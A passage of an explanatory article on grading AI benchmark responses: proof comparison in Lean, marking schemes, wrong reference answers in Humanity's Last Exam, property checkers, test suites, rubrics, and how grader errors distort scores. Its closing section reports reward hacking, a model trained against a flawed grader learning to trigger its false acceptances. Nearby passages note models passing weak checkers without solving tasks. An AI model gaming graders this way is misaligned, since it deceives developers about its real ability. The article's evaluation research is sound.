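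Nikolaou repeated the study in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with 19 proofs of three theorems. For each theorem, one proof was a rewrite of another that kept the same argument. None of the three rewrites had the same normal form as its original, because the commands for writing Lean proofs expand into different detailed steps. But the two proofs in each pair relied on exactly the same definitions and theorems in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library.

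Comparing what proofs rely on also has problems. A proof that only cites Mathlib's version of Euclid's argument scored 0.66 for similarity to the written-out version, while Goldbach's proof scored 0.88 despite using a different argument. Nikolaou alone decided which proofs should count as similar, and suggests asking a panel of mathematicians to rate them.

Lean's own notion of equality treats all proofs of a statement as equal, and Nikolaou confirmed this for all 70 pairs of proofs of the same theorem. This rule, called proof irrelevance, is deliberate. In Lean, we can store a prime as a number together with a proof that it is prime. If different proofs made different objects, there would be several versions of the prime 7. With proof irrelevance, Lean only has to compare the numbers. But a matcher also can't use Lean's equality to distinguish Euclid's proof from Goldbach's.

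### A reference proof as a guide

A grader doesn't need to decide whether a proof makes the same argument as the reference. A correct proof deserves full credit even if it has nothing in common with the reference, and a near-exact copy can still be wrong because, as Nikolaou notes, changing one symbol can make a valid proof invalid. Whether two proofs are the same matters for other purposes, such as finding out whether a model has discovered a new proof or recalled an old one.

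Even with more reference proofs, matching isn't enough to grade a proof. Alama ran an automated prover on a small theorem in algebra, and it found 374 proofs before it ran out of steps to try. Many of them may differ only trivially. The two shortest were probably the same proof, but Alama had to inspect them to see this.

Grading a proof therefore means verifying it. A reference proof can still help by showing one way to solve the problem and which steps are difficult. This is especially useful for incomplete proofs. Mathematics competitions typically award 0 to 7 points per problem, so the grader has to judge how far an unsuccessful attempt got.

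Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, use matching to choose the guide, but not to decide the grade. They collected correct solutions from an online forum and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from Google, grade each response in five steps:

1. Sort the reference solutions into groups with similar approaches.
2. Find the group that is most similar to the response.
3. Divide the reference solution into its main ideas and smaller steps.
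4. Distribute 7 points among these steps.
5. Look for errors in the response and contradictions with the reference, then award the points.

The grouping, the analysis of the solutions and the marking schemes don't depend on the response, so the grader can prepare them once and reuse them.

Mahdavi and colleagues tested this on 90 responses to difficult problems from the shortlists of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They also used responses by 12 models to problems from two 2025 olympiads, which the MathArena project had collected and people had graded. The table shows by how many points the automatic grades differed from the human ones on average:

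| Grader | MathArena | IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| One call to the model, no reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Nearest reference, no marking scheme | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| All five steps | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| All five steps, more points for ideas that are harder to find | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| All five steps, points for intermediate results | 1.26 | 1.20 |

The single-call grader was good at recognising complete proofs but almost never gave fewer than 3 points, even to worthless attempts. On MathArena, only 32% of its grades were within one point of the human grade, compared with 61% to 67% for the versions with a marking scheme. Giving every response the most common grade would have put 56% within one point.

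The reference solution alone made little difference on MathArena, and most of the improvement came from turning it into a marking scheme. The extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain, because averaging several grades from the single-call grader didn't consistently improve results.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, also found that the marking scheme helped most. They had three models write proofs for 145 competition problems, and experts scored the resulting 435 proofs from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem from the reference solutions, and the experts used it as a guide. These are the results for OpenAI's o3, the most accurate of six graders on most measures:

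| What o3 received besides the problem and the proof | Average error | Average score compared with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | 0.92 too high |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 0.48 too high |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 0.38 too low |
| Both | 0.96 | 0.01 too low |

When o3 graded proofs without a reference solution or marking scheme, it scored weak ones (worth 0 to 2 points) an average of 1.7 points too high. It scored strong proofs too low, and gave them 0.8 points more on average when it had this material. Ma and colleagues believe the grader can't judge progress without knowing what a full solution requires.

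Their final grader, ProofGrader, gives o3 both documents, runs it five times and takes the median score, which lowers the average error to 0.93. It is also useful for picking the best of several proofs. When o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, ProofGrader's picks averaged 4.14 points. The best available proofs averaged 4.62, and those picked by a grader that only decided between "correct" and "incorrect" averaged 2.48.

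Some of ProofGrader's agreement with the experts comes from using the same marking schemes as they did. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 newly generated schemes instead, its scores agreed less with the experts', even when the new schemes came from the same model and prompt as the originals. Other experts with their own scheme might also have awarded partial credit differently.

### Unusual but valid proofs

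A marking scheme based on one proof can penalize a different correct proof. Suppose the reference is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, and the scheme awards 2 points for multiplying the primes and adding 1. Goldbach's proof doesn't use this step, so a grader that only checks for the listed steps would deduct 2 points.

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in the grader they use to train a small model to write proofs. Their prompt, adapted from Ma and colleagues, describes the reference solution as "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity", meaning that following the reference is enough for full credit but isn't required. If a response uses another valid method, the grader should look for steps that play the same role as those in the marking scheme and award the same points. In Goldbach's proof, for example, showing that no two of the numbers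 share a prime factor could earn the points for showing that Euclid's new prime isn't on the list.

Qu and colleagues chose a stricter version of this prompt. It keeps the rule about other methods but also requires the grader to follow the marking scheme and automatically deduct points for omitted steps. These instructions can conflict when a proof is unusual. Even so, of the five prompts they tried on 438 MathArena solutions, the strict version matched human grades most closely. Its average error was 1.21 points, compared with 1.43 for the flexible version, after adjusting for the average score on each problem.

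The final grader doesn't receive the reference solution, because including it slightly increased the error in another test, from 1.19 to 1.26 points. So the reference can affect the grade only through the marking scheme.

Ma and colleagues compared flexible grading instructions with strict ones that penalised any deviation from the marking scheme. On average, o3's scores were 0.01 points below the experts' with the flexible instructions and 0.30 points below with the strict ones. For o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tended to give too many points, the strict instructions made the scores more accurate. Flexibility therefore seems to help only if the grader is good enough to recognise when an alternative step is valid.

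These averages could hide large penalties for unusual proofs. If one proof in ten uses an unexpected method, and the strict instructions affect only those proofs, an average loss of 0.3 points means they lose 3 points each on average. The loss could also come from many small deductions across all the proofs. To find out which, evaluators could collect correct proofs that use different methods and grade each one with the others as references. For example, Goldbach's and Furstenberg's proofs should both get 7 points when the reference is Euclid's.

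### Formal proofs still leave statements to compare

If a model writes its proof in Lean, a program can check every step. Lean accepts Euclid's, Goldbach's and Furstenberg's proofs that there are infinitely many primes, so the grader needs neither a reference proof nor a marking scheme.

However, a valid Lean proof doesn't always demonstrate what the question was meant to test. One of the proofs in Nikolaou's study derives the infinitude of primes from Mathlib's own version of the theorem. The proof is valid, but it is worth little as an answer to "Prove that there are infinitely many primes". A less obvious case starts from the fact that the sum of $1/p$ over all primes $p$ is infinite. Mathlib's proof of that fact relies indirectly on the infinitude of primes. A benchmark that requires an independent proof must therefore check everything the response relies on, not just the theorems it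 cites directly.

Another problem is that a language model translating an ordinary-language response into Lean can replace a faulty argument with a valid one, for example by using a library theorem. Lean then accepts the translation even though the response was wrong. Nikolaou suggests comparing the structure of the original proof with that of the translation, so in this case a grader does have to check whether two proofs give the same argument.

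Lean also can't tell whether a formal statement means what the question meant. If a model has to translate a theorem into Lean, the grader needs to compare its translation with a reference statement. For example:

- Reference: for every number $n$, there is a prime $p > n$.
- Response: for every number $n$, there is a prime $p \ge n$.

Any two proved theorems imply each other, even if they are about different things, so checking for implication in both directions isn't enough to show that one statement translates another. For example, to prove "If there are infinitely many primes, then $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational", we can ignore the assumption and prove that $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational. The other direction works in the same way. A grader that uses a powerful automated prover could therefore accept a statement about $\sqrt{2}$ as a translation of one about primes. Better provers make this problem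 worse, because they can prove more theorems from scratch.

Akbar Tabatabai discusses a stricter definition, in which the two implications must also cancel out. Going from $A$ to $B$ and back must be the same proof as assuming $A$ and concluding $A$. Whether they cancel out depends on what counts as the same proof. In Lean, any two implications in opposite directions do, because Lean treats all proofs of "if $A$, then $A$" as equal, so the stricter definition excludes nothing.

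Lean's built-in test for equal statements is too strict. It can unfold definitions and calculate, which is enough to show that $n + 0$ equals $n$. But because of how Lean defines addition, showing that $0 + n$ equals $n$ takes a short proof by induction. The test would therefore reject a translation that contains $0 + n$ where the reference has $n$.

Practical tests use an intermediate standard that limits how one statement may be proved from the other. BEq, which Qi Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, requires each statement to be proved from the other using only a restricted set of basic proof steps. A language model suggests the steps and Lean checks them.

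Each of the two statements about primes can be derived from the other in very few steps. If $p > n$, then $p \ge n$, so the reference implies the response. For the other direction, applying the response to $n + 1$ gives a prime $p \ge n + 1$, so $p > n$. By contrast, deriving either statement from the irrationality of $\sqrt{2}$ would require a full proof that there are infinitely many primes. A test of this kind also has to check that the proof uses the other statement, because otherwise the proof could cite a well-known theorem from the library in a single step.

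The restriction causes some false rejections. Suppose a translation defines a prime as a number $n > 1$ that divides $(n-1)! + 1$, where $(n-1)!$ is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to $n-1$. This is equivalent to the usual definition by Wilson's theorem, but a few basic steps won't prove that theorem, so the test will probably reject the translation. More powerful steps would fix this case, but would also make it easier to prove unrelated theorems from scratch. When the test finds no proof, the statements may still be equivalent, and a person may have to compare them.

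## Choosing questions, references and graders

A single reference answer isn't enough when a question has correct answers that differ in meaning. Benchmark developers can drop the question, rewrite it, add more references or grade the responses another way.

### Filtering the questions

Multiple-choice tests are a convenient source of questions, because the correct option can serve as the reference answer. But the options also show what kind of answer is expected and how detailed it should be. Without them, "Which of these best describes photosynthesis?" has many good answers. When Chandak and colleagues removed such questions, fewer than half remained, and these were skewed towards science and engineering, where questions more often have a unique answer.

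Changing the mix of subjects can change a score even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model answers 80% of science questions correctly and 60% of all others. Its accuracy is 70% if half the questions are about science, and 75% if three quarters are. Reporting accuracy by subject only partly solves this. The history questions that pass the filter, for example, probably ask for names and dates more often than for explanations, so they don't represent history as a whole.

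### Rewriting a vague question

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) criticises a question about metal fatigue in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. The question requires Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a repeatedly loaded part to the number of load cycles the part survives. The reference answer assumes 10 million cycles, but 1 million is an equally standard choice. A model that uses 1 million therefore gets no credit, however good its reasoning.

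A simplified question shows how much the choice matters: "What is the fatigue limit of a steel with a Basquin coefficient of 1,000 MPa and an exponent of −0.1?" If $N$ is the number of cycles, one common form of the law gives the stress as

$$\sigma = 1000\,N^{-0.1}\ \text{MPa}.$$

This is 200 MPa for 10 million cycles and 251 MPa for 1 million. No sensible tolerance would accept both.

Adding "for 10 million cycles" to the question isn't enough, because some engineers count two load reversals per cycle and write $2N$ instead of $N$, which gives 186 MPa. So the question has to include the formula. It also helps to specify that $\sigma$ is the stress amplitude, since the full range between the highest and lowest stress is often twice as large. The question becomes: "A steel fails after $N$ load cycles at a stress amplitude of $1000\,N^{-0.1}$ MPa. At what amplitude, in MPa and rounded to a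 whole number, does it fail after 10 million cycles?" The only correct answer is 200, and a rule-based matcher can grade it.

The new question requires only a short calculation. The vague version also tested whether a model could recall Basquin's law and recognise that the answer depends on the number of cycles. An engineer would want the model to state its assumption, but the new question doesn't reward this. To keep testing it, the author could leave the question open and store conditional references, such as "251 MPa if the response assumes 1 million cycles". The matcher would then have to read the explanation as well as the number.

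Some questions can't be made specific without changing what they test. For example, "Why did the Roman Republic fall?" could become "In which year did Caesar cross the Rubicon?", which has a single answer, 49 BC, but tests memory for dates rather than understanding of causes.

Benchmark creators can also design questions for matching from the start. Chandak and colleagues mention SimpleQA and BrowseComp, whose creators asked people to write questions with "single, indisputable, short answers" that wouldn't change over time.

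### Lists of reference answers

If a question has several correct answers that are not equivalent, its author can try to list them all. For example, a question might ask for the numbers 1 to 9 to be arranged in a 3×3 grid so that every row, every column and both diagonals add up to 15. There are eight solutions, all rotations or mirror images of one grid, so they are easy to list. The 4×4 version, with the numbers 1 to 16, has 7,040 solutions, which a program can still generate. The 5×5 version has more than two billion, too many to list in practice.

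For factual questions, it is often impossible to know whether a list of accepted answers is complete. Beijing has had many names, and an author who lists five may have missed a sixth. Specialists can check the responses that match nothing on the list and add the correct ones. But this favours the models tested while the list was growing, because specialists reviewed their unusual answers. New models' unmatched responses should get the same check, and the maintainers should regrade old models whenever they extend the list.

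A longer list of references also gives the matcher more chances to accept a wrong response. If it accepts 2% of wrong responses when comparing them with any single reference, and these errors are independent, then with ten references it will accept $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%, of wrong responses. The real figure is probably lower, because a response that is very different from one reference is often very different from the others.

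Sometimes a small change to the question makes the list unnecessary. "Name an odd number above 10" has infinitely many correct answers, but "What is the smallest odd number above 10?" has one. Asking for all solutions works too, because the complete set is then the only correct answer. However, finding the best solution or every solution can be much harder than finding one.

### Wrong references in Humanity's Last Exam

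For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) wanted questions with one known, unambiguous answer, and experts reviewed the questions in two stages. Scale AI, which built the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety, also offered rewards for error reports until March 2025.

FutureHouse, a research organisation that develops AI for science, concluded that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* found incorrect or physically impossible reference answers for 16 of 99 questions.

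The most extensive audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists first judged each question, its reference answer and the stored explanation. Several language models also tried each question eight times, to show where the models consistently disagreed with the reference. A second group of experts then reviewed this evidence and approved 668 questions without changes.

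For questions that seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and experts chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remained uncertain, for example because experts disagreed or because a solution needed unusual assumptions. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect grading, so not every revised question had a wrong reference.

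Zhai and colleagues then compared scores on the original and revised benchmarks, using only questions without images. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
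| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on questions whose wording or reference answer had changed and 10 points overall, so these questions must make up about 26% of the test. The ranking of the five models stayed the same, but Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 to 4.9 points.

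The revised scores may be too high or too low. Grok got 43% of the changed questions right after the revision but, judging from the table, only about 24% of the rest. Perhaps the experts could most easily repair questions that weren't very hard. The corrections may also lean towards answers that language models give, since the experts saw such answers while deciding. But some of the uncertain questions probably still have wrong references, which would lower every model's score.

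Most faulty reference answers were simply incorrect, rather than incomplete, vague or badly formatted. One question was about speculative decoding, a method of speeding up a language model. A draft model proposes the next piece of text, and the target model accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{P_{\text{target}}}{P_{\text{draft}}}\right),$$

where the two $P$s are the probabilities that the models assign to the proposed text. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate if the same model plays both roles. The reference was "less than 1", because a graphics chip can produce slightly different numbers in the two calculations. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, since the two probabilities are equal in theory. Adding "in theory" to the question would also rule out the old answer.

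Having specialists check thousands of references is expensive, so some researchers look first at questions where models agree with each other but not with the reference. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, flagged multiple-choice questions that at most one model had answered correctly. A manual check found two wrong answers in the key to a high-school exam with 25 such questions. Other flagged questions were just difficult or depended on images.

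Liang Yue and Eric Vance applied a similar idea to MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran 12 models on 5,406 questions. Of the 69 disputed reference answers, 63 were wrong, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases. This is an efficient way to find errors, but it misses any wrong reference answer that most models also give. Correcting only the disputed references therefore tends to raise scores.

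In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests language models, replaced Humanity's Last Exam in its index of model performance with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. The company had previously used 2,158 questions without images, but HLE-Diamond includes some with images, so we can't tell from a model's scores on the two versions how much of a change comes from corrected references. A language model still grades HLE-Diamond by checking whether each response matches the reference.

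### Property checkers

When a question has too many correct answers to list, a program can often test whether a response has the required property. A property checker for the 5×5 magic square puzzle confirms that each number from 1 to 25 occurs once and that the five rows, five columns and two diagonals all have the same sum. It needs no reference answer and accepts any of the two billion solutions.

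Such a program can accept wrong answers if its list of conditions is incomplete. For example, if the checker for the 3×3 puzzle doesn't require each number to appear exactly once, a grid with a 5 in every cell passes, because every sum is 15. Testing the checker on wrong answers that each violate a single condition can reveal such gaps.

AutomationBench, developed by the software company Zapier, applies the same principle to office work. A model has to complete tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. For example, it might have to close a customer's support ticket and enter a refund in a spreadsheet. It can take the steps in many orders, so comparing its actions with a reference list would reject good solutions. The grader instead checks the final state of the programs, here whether the ticket is closed and the spreadsheet contains the refund.

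The final state must also be free of unwanted changes. In the 657-task version that Artificial Analysis runs, some checks therefore pass at the start and must still pass at the end. In the refund example, such a check could be that all other tickets remain open. If the model causes any of these checks to fail, it scores 0 for the task. Otherwise, its score is the share of goals it achieved. The grader can still miss damage that the authors didn't foresee.

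A checker can also test a property that is easier to achieve than the intended one. Gupta and Joshi describe a benchmark where models had to find a general rule behind some examples, but the grader tested only whether the answer gave the right labels for those examples. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model passed without finding a general rule. Formal proof checkers have the same weakness if the formal statement differs from the question.

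### Test suites for code

Program equivalence is undecidable, so benchmarks usually run the model's code on a set of inputs and check the results. This accepts any correct method, but it also accepts a faulty program if no test exposes the mistake. According to Gupta and Joshi, using 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, lowered measured success rates by up to 28.9%. For 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real software, a deliberate search found a wrong repair that passed the tests.

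More tests aren't always better. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, 15.3% of programs from base models passed the original tests but failed an extended set. On inspection, only about half of such programs were wrong. The extra tests presumably checked behaviour that the question hadn't specified. In another study, language models wrote tests to repair a test suite, but 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

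Test suites can also inherit errors from a reference solution, because test writers often run one to get each test's expected output. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong, and tests based on a wrong solution can reject a correct program.

### Rubrics for long answers

A rubric lists the criteria that a response should meet, and a language model usually decides whether it meets them. Rubrics suit reports and explanations, which can be correct in many ways and which a simple program can't grade. An answer about the fall of the Roman Republic, for example, could earn points for accurately describing the power of generals over their armies.

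The criteria turn one difficult judgement into several easier ones, but errors can accumulate. GDP.pdf, a benchmark from Surge AI, has 100 tasks about long professional documents and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. A response passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. Suppose the grader wrongly marks 1% of the criteria that a response meets as unmet, and these errors are independent. A perfect response then fails with probability $1 - 0.99^{13}$, or about 12%. If the benchmark gave credit for each criterion, the same errors would lower the response's expected score by only 1%.

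A rubric also doesn't penalize mistakes that its criteria don't cover, and the grader may lack information it needs. In AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of work on business projects, the grader receives the finished report but not the files that the report cites. It is instructed to judge whether a citation is present, specific and well formed, which can't establish whether the source supports the claim.

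Benchmarks can combine these methods. In FrontierCode 2.0, models change the code of existing software. Tests check whether the change works, and a language model uses a rubric to assess other qualities that matter to the software's maintainers. A change that fails any essential check scores 0.

### Three questions for choosing a grader

The choice of grader comes down to three questions:

1. Do all correct answers belong to one equivalence class, or to a few that the author can list? If so, use matching and go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
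2. Can a program compute a canonical form of the answer? If so, use a rule-based matcher, and send any responses it can't read to a language model. If not, use a language model for all responses.
3. Is there a property that is easier to test than equivalence? If so, use a property checker or a test suite. If not, use a rubric or rewrite the question.

| Question | Correct answers | Grader |
|---|---|---|
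| What is this speed in m/s? | One class, with a canonical form | Rule-based matcher with a tolerance |
| Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis? | One class, without a canonical form | Language model as matcher |
| Arrange the numbers 1 to 25 in a grid with equal sums. | Over two billion, with an easy test | Property checker |
| Write a program that sorts a list. | Infinitely many, easy to run on examples | Test suite |
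| Why did the Roman Republic fall? | Many, without an easy test | Rubric |

A property checker can also be useful when there is only one equivalence class, if computing a canonical form is slow or no good program for it exists.

### What grading errors do to a score

Let $p$ be a model's true accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts, and $g$ the share of correct responses that it rejects. The measured score is

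$$s = p(1-g) + (1-p)f.$$

Correct responses that the grader accepts contribute the first term, and wrong responses that it accepts contribute the second. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 60%, and the grader has $f = 0.02$ and $g = 0.10$. Then

$$s = 0.60 \times 0.90 + 0.40 \times 0.02 = 0.548.$$

A second model is equally accurate but formats its answers in a way the grader reads more easily, so $g$ is only 0.02. Its score is $0.60 \times 0.98 + 0.40 \times 0.02 = 0.596$. The second model appears to be 4.8 points better, although the whole difference comes from the grader.

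Wrong and missing references have similar effects. If 10% of the references are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores 90% with a perfect matcher. False rejections lower the scores of strong models the most, because these models give more correct responses. False acceptances matter more for weak models. At a true accuracy of 5%, a false acceptance rate of 2% adds 1.9 points to the score, more than a third of the true accuracy.

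If the error rates are the same for every model, the grader preserves the ranking. The formula can be rearranged to

$$s = f + (1-f-g)\,p,$$

so with $f = 0.02$ and $g = 0.10$, a true difference of 10 points appears as 8.8. When Artificial Analysis made its grading more robust in August 2026, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same. That is what one would expect if the old errors affected most models about equally.

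Solving for the true accuracy gives the correction

$$p = \frac{s-f}{1-f-g}.$$

For the first model, this is $(0.548 - 0.02)/0.88 = 0.60$. The second model's score also corrects to 0.60 if we use its own $g$ of 0.02. If an evaluator instead uses the average $g$ of 0.06 for both, the corrected accuracies are 57.4% and 62.6%, which widens the false gap from 4.8 to 5.2 points. Evaluators should therefore estimate the error rates separately for each model, or at least for groups of models that write similar answers.

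They also need enough graded examples. Suppose people identify 100 correct responses, and the matcher rejected 10 of them. The matcher's actual false rejection rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%. With a score of 0.548 and $f = 0.02$, the corrected accuracy could then be from 57% to 66%, even if $f$ and the score are exact.

Some results show that the assumed rates are wrong. With $f = 0.02$ and $g = 0.10$, no model should score above 90% on a large benchmark. If one scores 95%, the formula gives a true accuracy of 106%. If $f + g = 1$, the correction is impossible because the expected score doesn't depend on the model's accuracy.

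### Matching as a training reward

When a matcher supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, random errors shrink the useful part of the reward by the same factor, $1-f-g$, so they mostly slow learning. Gupta and Joshi report that with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. But training collapsed for Llama-3.1-8B when 30% of the rewards were wrong. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy if the developer stops training after a fixed time.

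False acceptances that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous, even if they are rare at first. In a controlled experiment with arithmetic problems, a model trained with a grader that made such an error had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct grader. When a similar error occurred only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. Developers should therefore measure $f$ before training and keep checking accepted responses with an independent grader as the model changes.
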